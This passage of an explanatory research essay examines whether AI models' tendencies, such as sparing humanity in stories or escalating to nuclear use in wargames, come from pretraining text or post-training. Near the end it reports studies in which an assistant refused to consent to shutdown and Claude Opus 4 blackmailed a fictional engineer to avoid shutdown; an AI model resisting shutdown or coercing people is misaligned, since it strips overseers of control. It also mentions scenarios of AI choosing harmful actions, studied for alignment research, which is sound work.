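Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap. One reason for the gap is that Payne's games involved many decisions, with about 16 turns on average. A 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 27% of games, and reaching the 64% to 86% that he observed would take roughly 6% to 12% per turn. The rest of the difference probably comes from the situation. Payne's models faced an opponent who kept escalating, and they could move towards nuclear war in many small steps, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision and offered "no escalation" as one of five choices.

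Current assistants almost always avoid nuclear use when asked once, but often use smaller nuclear weapons in a long contest. Even the single answers vary when a prompt is repeated, and Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis prompts. For DeepSeek V3.2, 78% of the nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. Gemini chose no escalation more often than any other model (58% of answers) but also chose nuclear use most often (1.9%), so a high rate of restraint doesn't rule out occasional nuclear use.

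The benchmark also provides weak evidence that the training text matters. On average, models threatened or used nuclear force in 31% of their answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. In a smaller sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Models probably learn such facts in pretraining, but the researchers say that either training data or post-training could explain the differences between countries. Neither they nor Payne tested a base model, so the newer games show how assistants behave but not whether post-training caused that behaviour.

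### When the format changes along with the training

An assistant normally receives its prompt in a chat format, with special markers around the user's message, while a base model receives plain text and continues it. If each model gets its usual format, the comparison changes both the training and the format. Testing the assistant in both formats separates them. The invented rates from the start of this section might then look like this:

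| Survival rate | Plain text | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62% | Not tested |
| Assistant | 70% | 93% |

When both models receive plain text, training raises the chance of survival by only 8 points. The other 23 points of the apparent 31-point rise, from 62% to 93%, appear when the assistant moves from plain text to chat. Training multiplies the odds of survival by 1.4, and the chat format multiplies them by a further 5.7.

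An 8-point difference is also easy to miss. With 200 independent stories from each model, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so an observed difference of 8 points would be compatible with no effect. Detecting a true 8-point difference four times out of five would take about 550 stories from each model.

The chat markers may have an effect only because post-training taught the model to behave differently when they appear, so we can't conclude that post-training hardly matters. Testing the base model in chat format would help to settle this. If its survival rate were 64%, the format would add 2 points before post-training and 23 after it, and post-training would be responsible for most of the difference. If the rate were 85%, the format itself would favour survival, perhaps because it resembles helpful conversations in the pretraining text. A base model may never have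 seen the markers and may respond to them with nonsense, so a plain-text imitation of a conversation is a reasonable substitute.

Li and colleagues ran a partial version of this test. In their main experiment, the base model received only the opening of the story, while the later checkpoints also received an instruction to continue it, in chat format. They then gave the base model the same instruction in plain text. The instruction had a different effect on each of their measures for the *New Yorker* stories:

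| Measure | Human | Base, story only | Base, with instruction | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thematic unevenness | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Conflict and surprise | 41.0% | 79.0% | 68.9% | 36.5% |
| Variety of style (human = 1) | 1.00 | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Adding the instruction raised the base model's thematic unevenness almost to the human level, so the 8% shortfall that seemed to come from pretraining was largely due to leaving the instruction out. The instruction accounted for about a quarter of the fall in conflict and surprise between the base model and SFT, and for more than nine tenths of the fall in variety of style. It barely changed variety on the other two sources. These shares were not predictable in advance, and the share for survival could be anywhere in the same range. The researchers did not test the later checkpoints in plain text, so the effect of the chat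 markers is unknown.

### Base models that don't answer

A base model asked to choose between A, the asteroid misses, and B, a gift of $1 million, may add an option C or continue with the next question in a quiz instead of answering. Researchers often avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A and B. If A has a probability of 3% and B has 2%, A gets 60% of their combined probability. But the model would write something else 95% of the time, so the 60% may be weak evidence of which outcome it favours. Studies should report the combined probability of the two letters.

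Another solution is to put several answered questions before the real one, so that the base model can pick up the pattern. The examples should have nothing to do with survival, and A and B should be correct equally often, because a base model tends to copy whichever letter came up most. The assistant's prompt needs to include the same examples, or the two models will again be answering different prompts.

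Story continuations usually fail by turning into something else, such as an advertisement or another writing exercise. Discarding these stories can distort the survival rate. Suppose a base model writes 50 rescues and 50 extinctions, and researchers discard 10 of the rescues and 25 of the extinctions for this reason. The remaining 65 stories have a survival rate of 62%, although the model wrote both outcomes equally often. Researchers should publish the number of discarded stories at each checkpoint and say how far each one got before it turned into something else.

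### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

Comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it can separate the effects of human writing from those of post-training if the base model learned only from people. Olmo 3's base model doesn't meet this condition, because its midtraining added instructions. Newer base models may also learn from the text that chatbots have been adding to the web since late 2022. If an older assistant favoured rescue and its stories ended up in the pretraining text, a new base model could learn the tendency from them. A researcher comparing the two models would then attribute the tendency to human writing, even though it began in another model's post-training.

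This error makes the effect of post-training look smaller than it is. Suppose the base model's survival rate of 62% would have been 55% without any chatbot text. Its own post-training adds 8 points in plain text, but chatbot text had already added 7, so the total influence of assistants is 15 points.

A researcher with access to a full set of checkpoints can help test whether the base model is already partly an assistant by comparing the model just before and just after midtraining. A rise in survival endings would suggest that it is, although midtraining usually adds other material that could also explain the rise. A base model from before 2022 provides a cleaner sample of human writing, but it also differs in size, quality and subject matter, so it is better for checking the direction of the result than for measuring its magnitude.

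## Tracing the tendency to preference data and rewards

Comparing checkpoints can show that a model's survival rate jumped between SFT and DPO, but not what caused the jump. To find the cause, researchers can search the post-training data for examples that might have taught the tendency, or they can change the data or the reward, retrain the model and see whether the tendency changes. Searching takes fewer resources, but only retraining can show that particular examples were responsible.

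### The lighthouse keeper

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of a different tendency, the reuse of the same few words across stories. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small Olmo model five short prompts, such as "Write a story", and ran each prompt 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of all the stories and the name Elias in 26.5%.

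The researchers then looked for these words in published novels and in the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four models' families with public data. The figures are occurrences per million words:

| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining text | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
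| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

"Elias" is about 13 times as common in the post-training stories as in the pretraining fiction, which points to post-training. But it is 46 times more common again in what the models write. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, only 3,053 contain any of the 11 words. Their share rises from stage to stage:

| Stage | Stories | Share with any of the 11 words |
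|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Frequency alone can't account for the result. A model that simply imitated the post-training stories would use one of the words about 4% of the time, and even one that imitated only the last stage would reach 11%. A reward could make up the difference. Going from 3% to 88.3% multiplies the odds by about 240. Under the reward formula with β = 0.5, that would take an advantage of 2.75 points, so raters would have to choose the lighthouse story in about 94% of pairs. With a weaker penalty for change (β = 0.1), 63% would be enough. A rare kind of story can therefore become dominant if raters mildly prefer it and the penalty is weak, though the search doesn't show that this happened.

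The total of 78,958 may also be the wrong comparison. Many of those stories are fan fiction about cartoons, video games and Japanese media, and a request for a story about a cartoon character is unlikely to produce a character named Elias. Lighthouses may be much more common in stories that answer a bare request such as "Write a story". Hamilton and Mimno found them concentrated in generic fiction, although they didn't dominate any topic there.

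The rising share does not prove that preference optimisation is the cause, either. More than two thirds of the stories with these words are in the SFT data, and SFT can narrow a model's writing by itself. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* followed Zephyr, a small open model, through its training and measured the surprise per token of its stories under another model. Compared with the base model's stories, surprise was 24.9% lower after SFT and 24.0% lower after DPO, so the whole drop came from SFT. But in the Olmo 3 comparison, most of the narrowing in style came with DPO, so the stage responsible may depend on the model and the measure.

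The search has another gap, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted answer in each preference pair, while DPO learns from the contrast between the accepted and rejected answers. If lighthouses appear in 8% of both, the pairs don't favour writing about them overall, but they do if lighthouses appear in 8% of accepted answers and only 2% of rejected ones.

### Is the lighthouse the safest story?

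Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content. Both are common in the post-training stories, so a lighthouse keeper may be among the safest subjects left. They leave testing this idea to future work, but their own counts suggest that avoidance can't be the whole explanation. Training would have to rule out about 75,500 of the 78,958 stories to raise the share containing one of the 11 words to 88.3% by exclusion alone. Avoidance also doesn't explain why models choose Elias over every other harmless character, though it could explain why they don't write fan fiction.

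The same conjecture would apply to survival if training treats mass death as unsafe material. In that case, a quiet, bloodless extinction should remain more common after training than a gory rescue. Pairs like the hillside and the bunkers could test this.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* overstates the lighthouse study's result by calling it an "end-to-end attribution" of the habit to its source documents, since nobody retrained Olmo without those documents. The paper's own experiments also suggest that removing them might not restore variety. When the researchers gave models a list of overused names to avoid, the models began to overuse other names. Prompting differs from training, but a model trained without stories of successful interceptors might likewise write about evacuations instead, and its survival rate would hardly change.

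### Searching for survival endings

A search for survival endings would need more than a list of words, because "died" can appear in a story about a rescue. It could run as follows:

1. Extract the fiction from the post-training data with a classifier. Hamilton and Mimno's found 98% of the fiction in a test set, but a quarter of the passages it flagged weren't fiction, so someone needs to check a sample.
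2. Keep the stories in which people face a deadly threat.
3. Code each ending, from averted threat to extinction, without showing the coder which answer won.
4. Count the endings separately for SFT examples, accepted answers and rejected answers.
5. Find the preference pairs in which one answer ends in survival and the other in extinction, and count how often survival won.

The last step can show whether the preference data are strong enough to explain the change. Suppose, as an invented example, that survival wins 195 of 300 such pairs, or 65%. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.62 points, which multiplies the odds of survival by about 3.5 when β is 0.5. A starting rate of 60% would rise to about 84%. If the DPO checkpoint reached 97%, these pairs would not fully explain the increase. Length and quality could also explain the 65%, so the researcher should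 repeat the count on pairs whose two responses have similar scores for both.

There may be too few pairs to count. If one in fifty of Olmo 3's 6,876 DPO stories involved a deadly threat, only about 140 would remain. The researcher could then write pairs of endings and measure how training changed their probabilities. Rearranging the reward formula gives the reward that DPO implies:

> implied reward = β · log(p_after / p_before) + a constant for each prompt

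Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the SFT and DPO checkpoints give to the same ending. If DPO raised the probability of "the rock misses" more than the probability of an equally long and well-written ending in which it hits, the implied reward favours survival. This would show what the training rewarded, but not which examples produced that preference.

### Changing the preference pairs

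Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a behaviour to preference data and then retrained the model. After DPO, Olmo 2 had become more likely to comply with harmful requests that included a harmless formatting instruction. To find the cause, they used the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. For each of 378,341 preference pairs, they subtracted the average activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one. They also subtracted the average activations for the old behaviour from those for the new one, then ranked the pairs by how closely the two differences matched. Many of the top-ranked pairs were clearly faulty because the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

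The researchers then changed 30,000 pairs at a time and repeated the DPO training from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.7% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.9% |
| Swap the labels in 30,000 random pairs | 5.0% |
| Swap the labels in the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.7% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. The random controls show that the choice of pairs mattered. But swapping labels at random still cut the behaviour by about a third, so some of the 78% reduction came from label swapping itself. Without such a control, researchers studying survival could mistake general damage to the preference data for evidence about rescue endings.

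The rate also depended on which models wrote the answers. Twenty language models had written them, and GPT-4o had graded them. When Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair involving four over-represented source models, the rate fell as low as 1.2%, depending on how they chose the four. Some of what looks like a human preference in Olmo 2 may therefore come from other companies' models.

Swapping labels is an imprecise way to study survival. If the winning answer in a pair was both a rescue and better written, the swap also teaches the model to prefer worse writing. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes three other ways to alter a preference dataset: rewriting answers in place, adding outside data and generating synthetic pairs. Rewriting only the ending, so that Ines fails instead of succeeding but the writing style stays the same, comes closest to changing survival alone.

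Adding preference pairs to the training data can also correct a reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines features that reward models wrongly favour and adds pairs in which the answer with the feature loses. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. A reward model can thus favour something that people slightly dislike, so high scores for rescues don't prove that raters wanted them.

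### The wedding parties

Another way to test a reward is to train a model on it and see how the model's stories change. OpenAI once ran a version of this test by accident. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by a researcher known as Janus, retells an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time. A team there trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model that scored how positive a text was. Whatever the opening, the story ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model broke off the story and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

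The anecdote is second-hand, includes no counts and involves only prompts from a fiction dataset. Still, it shows how a reward for mood can change a plot. The sentiment model probably gave weddings its highest scores, and with too little constraint on the language model, its stories converged on them. A reward for cheerfulness could raise the survival rate in the same way, or it could steer the story away from the threat altogether, so that Ines gets married while the asteroid is still approaching.

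The rest of the post is mainly about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model with tendencies such as giving 97 most often when asked for a random number. Janus at first attributed these tendencies to RLHF, then added a correction after credible sources said that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. The correction doesn't affect the wedding story, because the training in that case did use a reward model.

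In March 2023, other researchers replied that RLHF does not especially cause this kind of collapse. They compared text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated answers, with a base model and with text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. The RLHF model did not show the same bias towards 97, and no model consistently gave the least varied answers across a handful of prompts. One reason may be that ordinary fine-tuning usually has no KL penalty.

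The reply is a fair warning against blaming RLHF by default, but it measured how much the next word varied on a few prompts, mostly about random numbers. A model's word choice can vary even if all its stories end the same way, such as at a wedding, so researchers have to compare endings to detect a loss of variety in them.

### Overly positive book reviews

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, tested whether tuning or sampling makes models too positive. They took 742 books from Goodreads, each with ten human reviews, and had models write up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier marked each review as positive or negative. The table gives the share of books with an average score above 0.95, which in practice means every review was positive.

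| Source of the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 after SFT) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat (after RLHF) | 82.1% |

The base model is close to the human reviewers, so the excess seems to come from post-training, but the measure exaggerates the size of that excess. If every book had the same chance of a good review, the four figures would correspond to about 70%, 75%, 92% and 98% positive reviews. Different developers also built Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat from the same base with different data, so the gap between the two models can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

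Sampling settings didn't explain the positivity. Wu and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 and let the models choose from wider or narrower sets of likely words, but a large gap with human reviews remained. At the most random setting, only about half of Llama 2 Chat's reviews were coherent. Asking for a review in the voice of a particular person helped more. It cut the share of books with only positive reviews from 82.1% to 58.1%, which was still far above the human level.

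Under the predictions set out earlier, this pattern fits a reward for pleasant text better than low-temperature sampling. But the pattern was found in reviews, and praise for a novel doesn't indicate who survives in it. Olmo 3's fiction did not become warmer than human fiction after post-training. The review study also found that Llama 2 Chat's reviews under-represented a topic whose keywords include "rob" and "kill", which is closer to the question of survival. Wu and colleagues suspect RLHF is the cause. If they are right, RLHF might lead a model to avoid death as a subject without making it favour anyone's survival.

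### A model that lets characters die

According to the model card for *Wayfarer-12B*, the makers of the text adventure game AI Dungeon trained the model because players complained that modern models were too nice and never let them fail or die. The developers started from Nemo, an open base model, and used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The first stage used 180,000 examples of instructions and answers, and the second used an even mix of text adventures and roleplay. To produce the adventures, one language model narrated while another played the user, until the text reached 8,000 tokens or the main character died.

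AI Dungeon, the maker of Wayfarer, says that RLHF has trained most models away from darkness, violence and conflict. The model card gives no measurements to support this, such as death rates for Wayfarer, the Nemo base model or an assistant trained with RLHF. The players' complaints are evidence that they noticed a problem, but players can't tell which stage of training produced it.

Wayfarer shows that developers can build a model meant to let characters die without any preference optimisation, by choosing different example answers for its training. Wayfarer started from a base model that had never been through RLHF, so it isn't evidence that SFT restored something RLHF had removed. The training data counts slightly against the developers' explanation, because a language model narrated the failures and deaths in it. If that model was an ordinary assistant, its post-training had not left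 it unable to write them.

A fair test would run the same adventures on the Nemo base model, on Wayfarer after each stage of its training, and on an assistant built from Nemo. If characters rarely died even in the base model's adventures, RLHF could not be the original cause. The results would apply mainly to games, since Wayfarer's training data refers to the player as "you". An assistant may spare the player's character to please the user but still let a city of strangers die.

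### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, but each of these tests treats the reward as something that post-training adds. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the scores for words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", with those for words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

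Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as it should if the rankings reflect a preference and not just a liking for certain words. The effect size, Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread), was 0.40 to 0.43. At 0.4, a random value from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Gemma-based models also favoured words about care, the closest the study comes to rescue.

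Christian and colleagues looked for the source in the language models on which the reward models were built. Both the pretrained and instruction-trained versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words. The researchers then trained their own reward models from the instruction-trained versions, using identical settings and preference data.

With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Across runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to close most of the gap. A reward model built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the Llama model at the largest amount of data tested. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method deliberately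 preserves part of the original model, which may be why the bias persisted.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that more data can't remove biases that the raters share, such as their taste for familiar text.

The study measured one-word answers, so it doesn't show how a reward model would score the end of an asteroid story. But it does undermine a simple division between text and alignment training. Suppose two developers use the same ratings, but one reward model scores survival 1 point above death and the other scores it 1.4 points above, with the extra 0.4 coming from its pretraining. With β = 0.5 and a starting survival rate of 60%, the first assistant reaches 92%, as in the earlier example, and the second reaches 96%. For the second assistant, preference optimisation multiplies the odds of survival by 16.4, of which the raters account for a factor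 of 7.4 and the reward model's pretraining for a further factor of 2.2. Someone comparing checkpoints would attribute the whole increase to post-training.

Pretraining can therefore affect an assistant in two ways, through the model it starts from and through the model that scores it. To separate these effects, researchers could build one reward model on Llama and another on Gemma from the same ratings, then use each to train both a Llama and a Gemma assistant. If assistants with the same starting model save people more often under one reward model than under the other, the difference comes from what the reward models inherited from pretraining.

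## Tracing the tendency to pretraining text

If people tend to write outcomes in which humans survive, a model could learn that tendency in pretraining. There are good reasons to expect human writing to lean this way, but most are arguments about what people probably write rather than counts from actual text. Researchers have also trained new models on altered text. These experiments show that a small amount of text can change a model's choices, but none measured whether the models favoured humanity's survival.

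### Why human writing might favour survivors

The argument rests on four premises, and only one of them has measurements behind it here.

| Premise | Basis | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| People who describe a danger they faced lived through it | Reasoned | Their companions may have died |
| No factual account of human extinction exists | Certain, since nobody could have written one | Fiction and forecasts describe it freely |
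| Disaster reports dwell on rescues | Reasoned | They also report death tolls |
| Popular plots resolve the threat | Partly measured, in films | Tragedy and much literary fiction |

The premise about narrators describes a selection effect. Suppose an avalanche kills 80 of 100 climbers. Only the 20 survivors can write memoirs about it, so every narrator survives even though most of the climbers died. But this effect applies only to the narrator. A memoir may describe all 80 deaths, so a model that learned from it might have Ines survive while everyone around her dies.

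There are no factual accounts of human extinction, so a model can learn about it only from fiction, forecasts and arguments. That doesn't mean survival is the usual outcome in writing about asteroids, since the most famous factual account of a large impact ends with the extinction of most dinosaurs.

A newspaper may give three paragraphs to the one miner rescued alive and one line to the forty who died. A model learns from every word, so it would get more practice describing the rescue than the deaths. Other reports open with the number of dead and contain little else. Finding out which kind is more common would require counting the reports of each.

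The film summaries that Tian and colleagues collected partly support the premise about plots. Their most common arc takes a character into trouble and out again, though an arc doesn't show who lives. Literary fiction fits the premise less well, since fear and sadness were more common than warmth in the *New Yorker* endings that Li and colleagues analysed.

Apocalyptic fiction is hard to classify as being about survival or death. A novel set after the end of civilisation needs living characters, so somebody survives, but billions of people may have died before the first page. Counting positive words would be easier than reading the books, but it might not separate the two, because "brave" and "beloved" can appear in obituaries as well as in rescue stories.

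Stories in which AI destroys humanity are the clearest exception to the argument. They matter most when the threat in the prompt is an AI, because the pretraining text most like that prompt includes these stories and many essays that give the same warning. A model that learned from this text could therefore write endings in which humanity usually survives an asteroid but rarely survives an AI. A researcher could test this by giving a base model prompts that differ only in the threat.

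### Counting outcomes in an open corpus

Olmo 3's training data are public, so researchers can replace the reasoned premises with counts. A total for the whole corpus would be of little use, because a model's predictions depend on texts that resemble the prompt. If those texts fall into genres, the expected rate is:

> P(survival | prompt) = Σ P(genre | prompt) × P(survival | genre)

P(genre | prompt) is the probability that a text with this opening belongs to a given genre, P(survival | genre) is the survival rate in similar texts of that genre, and Σ means adding up the results for all genres. An invented corpus shows how much the weighting can matter:

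| Genre | Share of all disaster texts | Share of texts resembling the prompt | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| Stories | 9% | 90% | 60% |
| Essays on human extinction | 1% | 5% | 20% |

People survive in 91% of all the disaster texts but in only 60% of those that resemble the prompt. If people also survived in 60% of a base model's stories, the model would closely match those similar texts. Someone who compared that rate with the overall 91% would conclude that the model was biased against survival.

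A count could proceed in five steps:

1. Search for passages that introduce a deadly threat, by meaning as well as by words such as "asteroid".
2. Sort them by genre and type of threat, and code the outcomes in the same way as for generated stories.
3. Record how many copies of each text the corpus contains, since a model trains on all of them.
4. Check that the threat and the outcome fall within the same piece of training text.
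5. Give the base model openings from each genre and compare its survival rates with the counts.

The fourth step is necessary because models learn from pieces of text of limited length. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used pieces of 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words, for most of its models' training. If a novel introduces an asteroid in chapter 1 and the crew destroys it in chapter 30, no piece contains both events, so the model gets no direct practice at predicting the rescue from the threat. Short stories and news reports may therefore teach more about outcomes than their share of the corpus suggests.

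Coding the stories is manageable because, with a survival rate near 60%, about 1,000 independent stories give a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Finding enough of them in trillions of tokens and deciding which ones resemble the prompt would take more work.

### Which texts lie behind an answer

A count shows what a model could have learned, but not which texts affected a particular answer. Influence functions are an older statistical method for estimating that. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. It estimates how an answer's probability would change if the training data contained one more copy of a given text:

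> influence ≈ −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L

Here f is a score for the answer, such as the logarithm of its probability, and L is the model's penalty on the training text. The symbol ∇ marks the direction of parameter change that increases each one fastest. G describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to the parameters, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The influence is positive if training on the text would make the answer more likely.

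In one of the answers, an early Anthropic assistant refused to consent to a shutdown and claimed to enjoy living and learning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal seems lonely and wants the crew to stay. Other influential texts described a man close to death in a desert and a person getting through a day of chronic illness. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts, including one about bishops after the American Revolution, only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer.

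The desert and the illness are human struggles, so writing about people who want to live may have contributed to what the assistant wrote about itself. Grosse and colleagues interpret the pattern as imitation at an abstract level, since they found no near-identical sentences in the training text and no sign of planning. The study is now mainly of historical interest, and it can't show how much of the tendency came from text and how much from alignment training. The answer came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the researchers calculated influences only for pretrained models and searched only a fraction of the pretraining text.

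The same study also found that a text had much influence only if the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the answer. For a request to translate English into Mandarin, a set of sentence pairs had an influence of 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first. If the same is true of disasters, training on a story that moves from the asteroid to the rescue makes a model more likely to write rescues, while a news report that opens with the rescue and then explains the danger has much less effect. A count of outcomes in a corpus should therefore record whether the danger or the rescue came first. However, the method only approximates small changes to a finished model, and full training may generalise across word order in ways it misses.

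### Adding and removing text about AI

Changing the pretraining text and training a new model gives much stronger evidence than influence estimates. Tice and colleagues did this to find out whether reading about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then from 50 billion tokens of midtraining data:

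- The unfiltered version learned from ordinary text.
- For the filtered version, a blocklist removed documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. It caught 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with more of the remaining text.
- The misalignment version learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems choose harmful actions.
- The alignment version learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems face the same temptations and act well.

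Other language models wrote the synthetic documents, which included news articles, research papers and science fiction. These documents made up about 1% of the training text in the last two versions. The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers averaged the results over both orders of the options and four wordings.

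The 2,671 scenarios based on articles had synthetic documents describing similar situations, about 2,800 of each kind per scenario. The other 1,503 scenarios, based on textbooks, had none. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column covers the article scenarios when the model was prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Base model, articles | Base model, textbooks | After post-training, articles |
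|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The aligned examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to scenarios without matching documents. All four models received the same post-training, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Before it, the odds of a misaligned choice were about eight times as high in the unfiltered version as in the alignment version. Afterwards, they were still about five times as high.

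This is good evidence that pretraining text can cause behaviour that survives post-training, but not that the text usually matters more than post-training. The safety examples used in post-training dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than with AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The post-training also didn't include reinforcement learning. Training directly against the behaviours in the test might have erased more of the difference.

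The misalignment version was the worst of the four base models on the article scenarios, but after post-training it did better than the unfiltered version. The researchers suggest that a model which has learned to represent bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the same kind of documents only in the last 1% of base training, the base model chose misaligned actions 74% of the time, and the assistant still did so 43% of the time.

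Changing the pretraining text about survival could therefore move a base model and its assistant in opposite directions. A model trained on more text about extinction might write more extinctions than another model before post-training and fewer afterwards. The simple reward formula doesn't predict this reversal, because the same reward should multiply both models' odds by the same factor. Researchers who change the survival stories in pretraining need to test both the base model and the assistant.

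Each version was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The reported error bars reflect only changes in the wording and order of the questions. Fine-tuning an aligned model on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, and Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on aligned examples did not protect against this.

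The experiment tested how models choose when playing an AI assistant, and some scenarios involved an AI avoiding its own shutdown. It did not test whether models prefer that people survive, or let them live when writing a story. The concentrated examples are also unlike ordinary writing, since no natural corpus contains thousands of documents tailored to each test question. The filtered model is a better guide to the effect of what people have already written, because its training data had existing text removed and nothing added. Its rate on the article scenarios fell by 14 points rather than 36.

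A survival version of the experiment could start from a finished base model. In one variant of the original, the researchers trained such a model on another billion tokens, half synthetic documents and half repeated midtraining data. A survival study could train one copy on accounts of disasters in which most people live, and another on accounts of the same disasters in which most people die. A third copy, trained on accounts that leave out the outcome, would show the effect of training on accounts of disasters at all.

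### Can documents teach concern for others?

An AI that doesn't resist shutdown may still be indifferent to whether anyone else lives. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) come closer to testing concern for others. They chose animal welfare partly because ordinary alignment training includes little about it, which makes the effect of new text easier to see.

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write a few thousand documents, such as institutional reports, that linked helpful and honest AI systems with empathy for non-human beings. The documents described organisations that considered animal welfare and achieved better results, but never instructed readers to care about animals. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on these documents and another on questions paired with compassionate answers. They then asked 26 questions about situations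 such as farming and wildlife management, and used a model to judge the replies.

The model trained on documents scored 77% and the one trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40%. According to the paper, the improvement extended to compassion for humans, who did not appear in the added documents. This result is the most relevant to survival because it suggests that text about one group can change how a model treats another. But a 15-question test of compassion is weak evidence of a preference for humanity's survival.

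The comparison between the two kinds of training is uneven. The document model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times as many as the question-and-answer model, because the latter learned only from the words of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and judged the replies, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own writing.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the effect lasts. According to the abstract, the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training, but the list of contributions describes it as surviving conventional fine-tuning. If the abstract is right, ordinary post-training can remove a tendency that starts in text. The effects in *Alignment Pretraining* lasted through more than two million training conversations, but those models had learned from about a thousand times as many tokens of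 added text. The amount of text may explain the difference, and so may Brazilek and Tidmarsh's training of only a small set of added parameters. A survival tendency learned from millions of novels and news reports would probably be more durable than one learned from a few thousand documents.

### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

In tests Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 and other models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a statement in which the company blamed its models' behaviour on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

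In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note that Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats, whereas the blackmail test had the model act on its own with access to email. They believe the model treated the unfamiliar prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and relied on what pretraining had taught it about fictional AI systems. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, since another name would weaken the link to Claude's safety training.

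The researchers' remedy was to add training text without removing any. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, and on synthetic stories about admirable AI systems. Although the stories were not about blackmail, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% when the researchers used a large set of both. In further tests, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

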